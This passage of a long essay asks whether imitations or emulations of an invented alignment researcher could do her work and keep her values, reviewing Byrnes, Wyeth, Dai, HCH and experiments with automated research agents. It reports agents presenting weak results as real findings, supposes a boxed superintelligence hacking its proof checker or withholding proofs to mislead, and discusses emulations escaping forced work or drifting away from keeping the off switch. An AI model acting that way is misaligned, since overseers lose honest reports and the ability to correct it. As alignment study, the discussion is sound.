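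A person's casual writing can also be a poor guide to how she would describe herself. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and adding more of them didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait, and often gave answers near the middle for people who scored very high or very low. Brock's papers and research notes are more relevant to her work than Facebook posts are to personality, but the most unusual things about her are probably also the ones a model would most easily replace with something more typical.

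### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model on many people's choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, which Kinzinger and Hartmann describe, by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of participants whose data was not used to train it, and it also works on some new kinds of experiment.

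Centaur is trained to model people in general rather than Brock in particular, although a developer could add her data afterwards. When Peng and colleagues tried this with their volunteers' data, the twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT. They suggest that the cause may be the older Llama model that Centaur is built on, or the way they formatted the questions.

A follow-up by Binz and colleagues found that the additional training companies give a model before release makes its choices less like people's. Telling such a model which person to imitate didn't improve its predictions of that person's choices in psychology experiments. A good model of how people choose might still be a better starting point for a twin than a chatbot, but the chatbot did better in the one direct comparison.

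### From survey answers to skilled judgement

*Identity from the Outside* calls the first version of Park's study the strongest evidence on whether a program can match a particular person, but says the study measures a deliberately narrow part of that question because it compares recorded answers. No one who knew the participants talked to the programs, and no one followed the programs over time.

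Companies already sell twins for market research, to predict what groups of customers will say, but even this is hard. By Peng and colleagues' figures, the twins' average answer was about as close to the human average as the average of a sample of ten people would be. Errors about individuals can partly cancel out across a group, but not for a developer who relies on one copy of Brock.

Surveys can still reveal errors in a copy. If Brock has held for years that people must be able to switch off AI systems, and her twin gives a different answer, the developer knows that the twin is wrong about one of her central beliefs. But a twin that gets such answers right may reproduce only her opinions, and the economic games suggest that a person's opinions can be a poor guide to what she does when something is at stake.

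Survey questions also present the decision and list the options, so answers on a scale from 1 to 7 don't test whether a copy would notice a problem unprompted. When Brock withheld her two findings, she first had to notice that publishing might be harmful, while her colleagues perhaps saw only a good result. She then had to weigh a harm that nobody could measure against the value of the work.

Averages also hide the decisions that matter most. Suppose Brock has produced 60 findings in fifteen years and published 58 of them. A copy that publishes everything would agree with her 97% of the time but be wrong about the two findings she withheld, which are the cases where her judgement made a difference. A high correlation with her decisions would be harder to achieve without reproducing her judgement, but it would be nearly impossible to measure with only two withheld findings.

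Normalising by self-consistency would also be difficult for decisions like these. Park and colleagues could ask the same survey questions two weeks later because people don't remember most of their answers. Brock would remember a finding she had decided to withhold, and would probably repeat her decision whether or not she would have reached it again from scratch. Without knowing how often she would reach the same decision from scratch, nobody could tell whether a copy that decided differently had failed to imitate her or had made a choice she might well have made herself.

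## Could a copy do the person's work, including alignment research?

Deciding whether to withhold a finding may take Brock an afternoon, but her research projects take months. To do her job, a copy would have to choose a problem, give up approaches that aren't working, and come to understand things Brock didn't know when the project began. Her career records cover some of this work much better than the rest.

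### What research leaves on record

| Part of the work | What an imitation learner could train on | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| choosing problems | proposals, plans, finished projects | ideas she dismissed without writing them down |
| noticing that an approach is failing | abandoned code, messages that end a project | what first made her doubt it |
| learning new ideas | what she wrote before and after | the change in her brain in between |
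| inventing concepts | drafts, and the paper that introduced the concept | most of the false starts |
| checking proofs and experiments | reviews, corrections, comments on code | checks she did in her head |

Checking research leaves the best record to copy from. Brock may have reviewed hundreds of papers, and each review pairs a paper with her response to it. Developers can also independently verify whether a proof is valid or an experiment replicates, so they can correct the copy when it is wrong. Inventing concepts leaves the worst record, because Brock may have done it only two or three times in fifteen years.

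Wei Dai, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. A philosopher proposes ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and updates a hidden state that affects how she will do both in future. Dai thinks machine learning might capture the evaluation, and developers could then search for the ideas that the program rates highest. But there are too few examples of proposing for a program to learn from, and nobody can observe the hidden state. He sees no reason to be confident that a system without these two parts would avoid disaster in the long run.

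Dai worries about philosophy because a powerful AI system could do enormous damage if it acted on a mistaken philosophical idea, such as a wrong view of which beings matter morally. Philosophers may overturn a conclusion after centuries, whereas a proof can settle a dispute in mathematics. He compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its answer any number of times. It may eventually stop at the right answer, but nobody watching can tell whether the current one is final. An imitation could match everything the machine has produced so far and still settle on a different answer later.

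One reader suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning left out of their training. If their answers kept agreeing as the models improved, people could start to trust them. Dai answered that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test. He would rather put the best researchers and philosophers in a safe place with no deadline, which gives up the speed that copying was meant to provide. His objection matters less for questions where an experiment can show that the copy is wrong, such as whether a program is hiding part of what it computes.

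### Joe after a year of study

The hidden state is also central to a dispute about continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill while working. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, uses the example of a man called Joe. Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating Joe as he is today, and that they can also imitate him after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that their training text already covers. But he doesn't think they can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to predict what Joe would become if he spent years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

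When Joe studies, the connections in his brain change, but in ordinary imitation learning, the program's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) stay fixed once training ends. Byrnes imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, and a second program that trains by predicting the first one's moves as the first improves over a million rounds. The developer then freezes the imitator's weights and has it play ten million more moves. Byrnes predicts that the imitator won't keep getting better, whereas the original learner could, because its weights would still be changing. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would discover the learning program itself, but no real computer could run such an imitator.

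Byrnes argues that writing notes is no substitute for changing a model's weights. In his second thought experiment, developers train a language model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model couldn't build on what it read. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, and he thinks there are too few layers to work out what a matrix is, then how matrices multiply, and then what an eigenvector is. If the model writes itself a note, it has to interpret the note from scratch in the same number of layers. A person with the same books would need weeks, but her brain would change as she read, so she would start to understand the later chapters.

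Nobody has run this experiment. One critic replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that each pass could build on earlier ones. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought more training on long tasks might improve them. The critic also doubted that automating AI research requires many new concepts, since statistics and machine learning already supply most of the ones it uses. This argument applies less well to alignment research if that field still lacks some of its basic concepts.

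The evidence on whether a frozen network can imitate learning is small-scale. Several papers claim to have shown it, but Byrnes objects that a student who has watched a teacher find the winning strategy can copy that strategy without learning how to find one. He proposes stopping the recordings while the teacher is still improving and seeing whether the student goes on to overtake it. He knows of no paper that reports such a result, but one of his readers trained a small network with a running memory on 50-step recordings of a program learning which of several slot machines pays best. The network kept learning until the 100th step. However, the rule it had to imitate fits on one line, and Joe's way of learning is presumably more complex.

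### Learning how Joe learns

Cole Wyeth, who proposed training on brain recordings, answered Byrnes that a program could learn Joe's learning algorithm by imitation. An ordinary frozen imitator has a fixed policy π(a | s). Wyeth's imitator would also have a state w that changes as it works:

π(a | s, w), with w(t+1) = U(w(t), s(t))

U is a learning rule. Training would select both π and U for how well they predict Joe over long recordings. To predict what Joe does in December from a recording that starts in January, the program needs a U that changes w roughly as the year changed Joe, but nobody has to specify what he learned.

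Byrnes asked what would drive the changes in w. He argued that if developers added another learning method, such as rewards for success, to an imitation of Joe, the result would be only partly an imitation, and the added method might change its aims. Wyeth replied that he wanted a program trained solely by imitation, which would learn as it worked because people do, and in the way they do. He conceded that developers would first need a good continual-learning algorithm.

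The two then agreed that imitation could in principle find Joe's learning algorithm if developers can write down a family of algorithms that includes it. Byrnes doubts that the search is practical. He says that even ambitious searches for learning algorithms choose among options that about 100 yes-or-no answers could specify, and the source code of a learning algorithm contains far more information. Brock's record would also be a poor guide for the search, because it leaves out most of what she read, heard and thought while she was learning.

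Byrnes pointed out that if Wyeth's idea worked, the rest of his plan would be unnecessary, because developers could run a million copies of Joe at a hundred times human speed and have them work on alignment. Wyeth wanted to find safe ways of improving the copies beyond making them faster. His reasons were that nobody knows how a person would think after a thousand years, and that running copies for shorter periods on many problems, though powerful, would probably be much less capable than other methods that are easier to build.

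An emulation avoids the search because its learning rules would come from biology, but neuroscientists haven't worked out those rules. A frozen emulation would have the same difficulty as Joe's imitator.

### Chains of short imitations

If nobody can copy a year of a person's learning, developers could instead copy a day of her thinking and connect many such days. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a structure like this called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from copies of herself, and each copy can consult further copies, so no copy has to imitate her for long. For example, Brock might ask whether a monitoring method can miss a hidden computation. One copy could list ways of hiding it, another could look for the smallest example that would defeat the monitor, and a third could check the proof that the monitor works.

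*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Paul Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a more ambitious goal than copying a researcher. Christiano wants AI assistants that can become arbitrarily powerful, compete with unaligned AI, and only try to help their operators.

In one version of the training, Brock answers questions with help from the latest program, which then learns from her answers, and the cycle repeats. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen argued that if Brock ends up managing the copies, the program gets no further training in lower-level jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager to read. He preferred a flexible organisation in which the copies decide who does what, and ask the real Brock whenever her answer would teach them enough.

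Copies can also work in sequence, with Monday's copy leaving notes for Tuesday's. Suppose each one has a 0.99 chance of keeping the thread, meaning that it understands the notes, does a sensible day's work and passes on what matters. If the chances are independent, the probability that a hundred copies in a row all succeed is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Over a working year of 250 days, the probability falls to 0.08. A tree of copies has the same problem if every answer matters. If Brock asks three copies, and each copy asks three more until there are four levels below her, the probability that Brock and all 120 copies get it right is 0.30.

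Catching errors makes a big difference. If a checker notices nine out of ten bad days and has a fresh copy redo them, about one day in a thousand goes wrong unnoticed:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

But if the checker is another copy of Brock, it may well miss the same mistakes.

The notes create another limit even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a copy needs a tenth of a day to absorb what an earlier copy worked out in a full day, and needs all the earlier work in order to continue. If the chain has already done W days' worth of work, the next copy spends W/10 of its day reading and adds the rest:

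W(next) = W + 1 − W/10

After ten copies, the chain has done 6.5 days' worth of work. The developer can keep adding copies, but the total will never exceed ten days' worth, because reading that much earlier work would take a copy's whole day.

Dividing the problem avoids this limit when each copy needs only part of the earlier work, as with a proof made of separate lemmas. It helps much less with a new concept that every later step relies on. If Byrnes is right about linear algebra, a copy based on a language model might not be able to absorb such a concept from notes at all. Wyeth is more hopeful and would weakly bet that today's methods need only small changes, such as periodically retraining a model on its own reasoning. That would store earlier work in the weights, so the next copy wouldn't have to read it. Byrnes thinks a closed group of language models could not teach itself useful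 new concepts this way.

### AI researchers that copy nobody

Anthropic has already used chains of short sessions for alignment research, in its August 2026 follow-up where Claude trained other models to behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten failures in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent started every attempt in a new session, with a file listing its earlier attempts and their scores.

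Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks, by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method's overall score was the geometric mean of its fractions, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark got zero. Any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents could use the scores to tell each day whether the work was going well, which a chain of Brock's copies would often be unable to do.

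The experiment also included 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' result looks better for being the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

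In a test more relevant to copying, 30 new runs each started from one of the human ideas. They did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that a developer would gain little from having a copy of Brock propose where to start on problems with a good score to aim at. It doesn't mean human ideas are useless, since the agents in both groups had read the same research literature. The agents also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

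The results were much worse when agents had no score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. They completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

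The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own, so they did not fail because they lacked ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then never fundamentally changed course. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, and didn't start again.

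Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested later on one of the papers, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. But OpenAI's 81-page system card, its official description of the model, doesn't mention this.

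### What a copy of Brock would add

The agents in Kirgis's experiment lacked an experienced researcher's judgement to recognise when a project isn't good enough and abandon it. Brock developed that judgement over fifteen years, so a frozen copy of her could have it without learning anything new. Byrnes's argument allows for this, because judging a week-old project mostly requires abilities Brock already has.

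A copy that only wrote reviews might change little, since the agents already had critics and didn't act on their findings. The developer would have to let the copy stop a project and order a new start. With that authority, the copy's mistakes would do more harm, because a researcher who abandons every project at the first bad result also makes no progress.

Brock's existing record has few examples here too. If she has abandoned a dozen projects in her career, a program has twelve examples to learn from, and in most of them the record won't show what first made her doubtful. But a developer could create more examples, much as in the DAgger method, by showing her the agents' unfinished projects and recording whether she would continue, change course or stop. If she needs three days to understand each project, she could judge about 80 in a working year.

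The developer could also collect such decisions from a hundred researchers, which would give about 8,000 examples instead of 80. A program trained on all of them would probably recognise hopeless projects better than a copy of Brock would, to the extent that experienced researchers agree on which ones are hopeless. Brock's judgement would matter where they disagree and the developer has some reason to trust her over the others.

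Even a copy that could do all of Brock's work might not keep up with other AI. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth suggests that people running as emulations could do alignment research a hundred times faster. But he expects a large "alignment tax", the efficiency lost by using a safe method instead of the most efficient one. Human brains are probably inefficient compared with what AI developers can build, and he guesses that the gap would grow as systems improve. His plan therefore works best if governments or companies pause the more dangerous kinds of AI development. Otherwise, the copies would have to make themselves more capable without changing what they care about, which Wyeth considers very hard.

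## Would a faithful copy share the original's values and keep them?

Suppose the scan of Brock, the invented researcher, missed nothing, and the engineers got every update rule right. Suppose also that she survived the scan, which present methods wouldn't allow. Her emulation wakes up with every memory, habit and scruple she had that morning. It may still not want what Brock wants, because some of her wants are about herself, and there are now two of her. Even if it wants the same things at first, a year of work might change what it wants.

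### Wyeth's four claims

Cole Wyeth regards a fast emulation of a person as proof that an agent can be smarter than somebody and still be aligned with her. He suspects that it is essentially the only example. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he divides this view into four claims:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. |
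| strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of giving its own wellbeing no special weight. |
| weak upload necessity | For a typical person, it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with her unless an emulation of her is at its core. |
| strong upload necessity | A perfectly aligned successor that isn't an emulation is impossible. |

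Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency, mostly because he is fond of the person he was ten or fifteen years ago and can't imagine letting anyone kill him. He expects that an emulation that came to rule the world would protect its original and try to stop its own successors from harming her. But he concedes that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take back its old life. The boldest version of the safety proposal, with its thousand years of research in a closed simulation, could seem like such forced work to the emulation. Caring "a little" is also a low standard for someone about to design a superintelligence.

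He thinks strong sufficiency is roughly true of some people, those sentimental enough about their originals to serve them in almost any circumstances. Torture could probably turn nearly any emulation against its original, though he considers this a small share of what might happen. He worries more about the emulation's mind moving away from Brock's over time. It would then have to keep studying her just to know what she wanted, which would be impossible if the scan had killed her. He suspects that in most cases strong sufficiency would eventually decay into the weak kind or worse.

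Wyeth's example for weak necessity is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning them from her behaviour. He argues that to predict what Brock would want across a huge variety of tasks, the system might need a model of her so detailed that it would amount to an emulation. A reader objected that any powerful goal-seeking program that deals with Brock will model her accurately, whether or not it is trying to help her. Wyeth replied that building a model of someone differs from making it central to one's decisions. That is true, but it doesn't show that the model must be so detailed. A system that asked Brock before doing anything important might manage with a much cruder one. Wyeth would like to see a theorem on this and knows of no airtight argument either way.

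Strong necessity rests on the idea that a person is the only source of her own values. Wyeth accepts that selfless altruists may be a counterexample, since two of them could want the same world without being copies of each other, though he suspects that even they would build slightly different ideal worlds. Another possible counterexample is a superintelligence that is locked in a box and only supplies mathematical proofs for a program to check. It could serve Brock's goals without containing a model of her, but Wyeth fears that it would hack the checker or withhold some proofs to mislead people. The claim depends heavily on the word "perfectly", because an agent that shared 99% of Brock's aims would be good enough for most purposes.

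Wyeth is more confident that emulation is necessary than that it is sufficient, since no law of nature forces people to cooperate with their emulations. Sufficiency matters more for the safety proposal, because if Brock's emulation wouldn't act on her values, it doesn't help to prove that nothing else would.

### Two people who want the same life

Brock wants people to keep the power to switch AI systems off, and her emulation can want the same and work with her towards it. Both can also want her son to be happy, but each wants to be the one who reads to him at night. Brock also wants her own job and flat, and her name on the proof she has half finished. These are indexical values, which refer to whoever holds them. The emulation has inherited them word for word, but when it thinks of "my son" or "my flat", "my" refers to the emulation instead of Brock.

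A simple formula shows how identical minds can have conflicting aims. Let G be how well things go for the causes Brock cares about, and let L be how well the life of a particular person goes. If h is the holder of the values and b is the weight she gives to her own life, then:

U(h) = (1 − b)G + bL(h)

Brock and the emulation have the same formula and the same b, but a different h. Suppose a year of hard, lonely work by the emulation would raise G by 10 and lower its own L by 6. Brock, whose life doesn't change, gains 10(1 − b) and favours the work whenever b is below 1. The emulation gains 10(1 − b) − 6b, which is positive only if b is below 0.625. With b = 0.5, both favour the work. With b = 0.7, Brock wants it done and the emulation refuses, although neither has changed her mind.

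A person can also disagree with her own future copy. A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to experience both futures, so she hopes the copy will choose the 2 units. But the copy feels only its own pleasure, so it takes the 1 unit. An egoist who foresees this has a reason to change her values before she is copied, if she can.

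Dai considers several ways a mind could become selfish. In one, an agent starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. If people worked like this, Brock and her emulation would start to lose their special concern for each other as soon as they looked at different walls. Dai also notes that such an agent might later decide these changes were mistakes and rewind them. If it rewound far enough, it would no longer be selfish. He doesn't know whether people should freeze their selfish values or rewind them.

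Wyeth proposes to "re-center" the values, so that the emulation wants for itself whatever Brock wanted for herself. This gives the emulation coherent aims but doesn't solve the problem of the flat. He accepts that re-centering can fail for people whose values are highly indexical, and suspects that an emulation would be good enough for some people but not for others. Dai gave the example of people who want power themselves and wouldn't be satisfied if a copy had it.

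A developer could therefore choose originals whose most important aims are impersonal and agree on the personal matters before the scan. Brock, for example, might decide then who will have the flat. The emulation would remember promising to accept that decision, but it would also be the one who has to keep the promise.

### "Is it me?" and "does it want what I want?"

Philosophers have mostly asked whether an upload would be the same person. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers considers a scan that leaves the original unharmed. It is natural to say that the original is still the same person and the upload is someone else. This suggests that the upload would be someone else even if the scan had killed the original. But if engineers replaced a person's brain bit by bit while she stayed awake, it is just as natural to say that she survived.

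Derek Parfit argued that identity matters less than people think. *Never forget where you came from*, a summary of his view for a Stanford lecture, explains that identity is all or nothing, whereas psychological links such as memory, intention and character, which he called Relation R, come in degrees. These links connect a person only weakly to her distant future self, and something like them connects her to other people. Parfit concluded that people should care less about the boundary between themselves and others.

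For the safety proposal, developers need to know only what the emulation wants, not whether it is Brock. A developer could decide that it isn't Brock and still trust it, as he would trust a twin who shared her principles. He could also decide that it is Brock and find that it no longer cares about the off switch, as people sometimes abandon their causes. Identity matters mainly because the emulation's beliefs about it may affect how it behaves. If it thinks it is Brock, it may feel that somebody has stolen its flat. If it thinks it is a new person with Brock's memories, it may give up the flat but also feel less bound by her promises.

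If the scan destroys the brain, Brock's copies would have no living original to compete with, but they could still compete with each other, since each would remember the same home and son.

### What would change the copy

Even if the copying is flawless, the emulation's values can start to drift because it and Brock have different experiences from the first minute. Some of the emulation's experiences would be unlike anything a person has been through.

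One of Wyeth's readers predicted that a very fast copy would find conversation with humans boring and would quickly diverge from the original. The problem is much smaller at five times human speed, where a reply that takes a person one minute is only a five-minute wait for the copy.

A very fast emulation would also be isolated, because only other emulations could talk at its pace. If they were all copies of Brock, they would share her background and probably miss the mistakes that come naturally to her. Power could change the emulation too, since people would depend on its conclusions and few could check them. Knowing that it is a copy its makers can pause, duplicate or restore from last week's backup might also make it care less about its own death, or much more about the rights of software.

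Evidence suggests that adults' character is fairly stable over an ordinary life. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that measured people's personalities repeatedly. For measurements 6.7 years apart, the correlation was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. In Park and colleagues' study, the correlation after two weeks was 0.95.

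It is tempting to extend these figures to a long-running emulation. A century contains about 15 intervals of 6.7 years. If each one weakened the link by the same factor:

0.74¹⁵ ≈ 0.01

By this calculation, almost nothing distinctive about Brock's personality would remain after a hundred years. The calculation is too pessimistic, because part of the gap between 0.74 and 1 is measurement error, which doesn't accumulate, and because some differences between people last for decades. But the correlation can also miss changes, because it measures whether people keep their places relative to one another. It would stay at 1 if everyone became more suspicious by the same amount, and a strange environment might well change all the copies in the same way. Personality also isn't the same as values, since a conscientious person who changes sides usually remains conscientious.

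In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson used ordinary economics and social science to predict what a society of emulations would be like. He expected most emulations to descend from only a few hundred people and to run at around a thousand times human speed. Many would be short-lived copies that do one task and then end or retire. He also expected minds to become less flexible with experience, so an emulation would have to retire after perhaps a century or two of work. If he is right, an emulation of Brock in year 400 could no longer do good research, even if its values were intact.

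Hanson's economy would also change which values are common without changing any individual's values. Suppose 1% of emulations don't mind if their copies end after an afternoon, and this makes them more useful, so in each round employers make 50% more copies of each of them than of other emulations. After ten rounds, their ratio to the others has grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and they make up 37% of the workforce. A developer who kept copying whichever version of Brock finished the most work could have the same effect on a smaller scale, by selecting against the version that stops to ask whether a finding is dangerous.

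### Do people endorse how they have changed?

Wyeth responded to the worry about drift by saying that people usually endorse the way their values change, so change isn't necessarily bad. Brock has changed her views when experiments contradicted them, and a copy that could never do that would be a worse researcher.

His critic thought this endorsement was mostly an illusion. The critic guessed that 70% of it came from people judging their present values by those same values, 20% from a wish to justify past decisions, and only 10% from changes that the earlier self would have approved. The critic could imagine becoming, over several hundred years, someone their present self would find horrifying. Wyeth replied that his own past self would approve of him. When the critic mentioned that small children would want their future selves to spend more on sweets and toys, Wyeth said that he had wanted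 to play with swords at that age and still did. He added that minds are much more stable once they mature.

A 2013 study supports part of the criticism. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about changes in their personalities, values and preferences. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change relatively little in the next. So if Brock says before the scan that her values are settled, that is weak evidence that they will stay the same.

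Approving each change also doesn't guarantee approving the overall result. Suppose the emulation decides in its first year that people may give up the off switch during short emergencies. In the second year it accepts longer emergencies, and in the third it lets an AI system decide what counts as an emergency. Each year's version may find the latest change reasonable, even though Brock would have rejected the final position.

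The developer of an emulation can save it on the first day and later ask the saved version what it thinks of the current one, a check that isn't possible with living people. The saved version may object only because it hasn't seen the evidence the current version has. But if it first spends a month going through that evidence, it may change for the same bad reasons the current version did. The check would work best when the current version can point to something specific, such as an experiment, that the saved version can assess in an afternoon.

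### Values far from the conditions that formed them

Wei Dai has raised a more basic worry, which applies to people as much as to copies. Human values formed in a narrow range of conditions, and he sees no reason to assume they work well outside it. Like machine-learning systems, they may fail under distribution shift. People who gain enormous power quickly may face choices their moral development hasn't prepared them for, temptations no one has had to resist before, or arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai calls these human safety problems.

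He illustrates the point with someone who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. Most people's moral instincts give little guidance on whether it is wrong to shut the game down, or whether it matters that the player saves it first, intends to resume it, or has another computer running exactly the same creatures. An emulation would face these questions in practice, because it is a program that someone can save, and its colleagues may be copies of itself. An emulation of Brock would have to decide whether closing down a copy after an afternoon's work is like killing someone or like forgetting an afternoon, and her fifteen years of good judgement about research would hardly help with that.

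One reply is that people can reason about new cases, and that explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. *Beyond the human training distribution* argues that people have some skill at extending their values to strange situations. For example, they rarely conclude that it is moral to hack the display that measures success. But when people get it wrong, they are more likely than AI systems to end up with something actively evil rather than lethally indifferent. Another commentator trusted gut feeling more than reflection, because a grand theory can recommend killing a class of people even when doing so still feels wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from the same narrow range of cases. He later suggested that gut feeling and reflection can check each other, though both can fail in the same direction.

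Dai suggests that emulations could be safer than living people if they lived in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, with other people around them and protection from manipulation. This supports emulating people but counts against running one of them alone for a thousand years. The protection would also have to be strong, because someone with a saved copy of Brock could try thousands of arguments on it, restoring it after each failure, and then use the one that worked on the copy that makes the decisions.

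### Making an emulation cleverer

Even a copy that kept Brock's values might need to become more capable, because other AI systems would be improving. Wyeth thinks some kinds of growth are safe. The emulation could write its own software tools, as long as it understands why they work and they are not large trained networks. He also suggests using an unchanged emulation to improve the living person. A very fast emulation of the next twenty seconds of Brock's thinking could warn her that she is about to regret a step in her reasoning. He admits the emulation would need a reliable target, or it would steer her wrongly.

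He doubts that tools alone would be enough. The emulation would also have to reason better than Brock does. It would then face the tiling problem, which is how an agent can build or become a more capable successor and know that the successor will keep its goals. This is hard because the less capable mind has to judge the more capable one. Brock can check a student's proof, but an emulation with her abilities might not understand why its improved version had changed its mind about the off switch.

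One of Wyeth's readers gave an extreme example of such changes, in which a rival builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory, where a person holds about seven, and can split into several thinkers and merge again. Nothing in Brock's life shows what she would care about if she could hold a million things in mind at once. Much smaller changes to the brain, such as a drug that affects dopamine, can already alter character. The brain also has no separate part for values that engineers could leave alone while they improve the rest. Enhancement would therefore remove much of the reason for trusting a copy, because the trust came from knowing the person.

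The same reader asked who would win if one company used only faithful emulations and another gave up everything human for the sake of intelligence. Wyeth thought governments might ban the second company's methods, or emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no loss of efficiency. He also suggested that a few early emulations might take decisive action to end the danger. The first and last of these answers require cooperation or force, and the second assumes that someone has solved the tiling problem.

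An enhancement can at least be small and reversible. The emulation's makers could enlarge its working memory by one item, run it for a month beside an unchanged copy, and compare their decisions. This test would catch sudden changes in character better than slow ones, and each month of testing would leave the emulation further behind its rivals.

### If some values are correct

The argument so far has taken Brock's values as the standard. Dai questions this. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, he lists possible views about the nature of values and says that he isn't certain of any. Five of them have different consequences for a copy, and the first row here combines two:

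| If this is true | A faithful emulation of Brock |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value. | may faithfully preserve her mistakes |
| There are no such facts, but there is a right way to turn confused feelings into consistent preferences. | may do this wrongly and end up with values that are wrong for her |
| There is no right way, but each person's reflection leads her to a stable answer. | is a good starting point, since her own reflection is the standard |
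| Reflection can lead the same person to different answers, depending even on whether she drank a coffee first. | may disagree with another copy that started out identical |

In the discussion of Wyeth's post, Dai argued that if there is a right way to work out one's values, many emulated people might never find it because they lack the philosophical ability or interest. For those people, the opposite of Wyeth's claim could be true, and a perfectly aligned successor might have to be something other than an emulation.

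In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines people's grounds for trusting them. They also think humanity's moral record is bad enough that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. An exact copy would inherit any such faults in the original person's values.

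Wyeth thinks the third row of the table is basically right. He also thinks a person's values may be about as complex as her mind, so working them out exactly would mean running the mind. But he isn't sure that every person's values converge on one answer, and people whose values don't would belong in the fourth row.

He also denies that his plan depends on this view. If there is a correct way to complete one's values, only some emulations need to find it, or build an AI system that can. They would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed. As a precaution, developers could choose philosophically able people to emulate first. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI?* argues similarly about AI in general that users can hand the problem to an aligned system if it is at least as good as they are at this kind of philosophy.

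Dai still fears that people who control the resources of whole stars might do terrible things with them before anyone corrects their philosophy. People chosen for philosophical ability would also be unrepresentative of the public. He expects far more of them to be atheists, for example, so many people might oppose giving them power. The first emulations might also turn out to be selfish once they had power.

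In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai compares such plans to home-made encryption. As an intern, he quickly broke a random-number generator that its inventor had confidently planned to use in a product. He argues that philosophers are just as prone to overconfidence, but nobody can refute a bad philosophical theory as decisively. He would like the designers of any safety scheme to explain why its outcome would be acceptable under each plausible view of values.

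By this standard, copying does best when the copies can still learn and nobody has to act irreversibly on their first conclusions. A frozen copy of Brock could never correct a moral mistake that took her years to notice. That hardly matters if the copy only checks proofs for an afternoon, but it matters a great deal if the copy writes the specification for a superintelligence.

Dai would prefer to pause AI for decades and make people more intelligent before anyone tries this. Wyeth would welcome such a pause but doubts it could last, because cheaper computing power would make it steadily harder to enforce. He is also less troubled by a future that falls 10% or 20% short of its potential than by one in which AI has killed everyone.

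## Could a good imitation of a human still be dangerous?

A copy could disagree with Brock about many things and never harm anyone. Cohen and Hutter argued in *AI Magazine* in November 2025 that an advanced program trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

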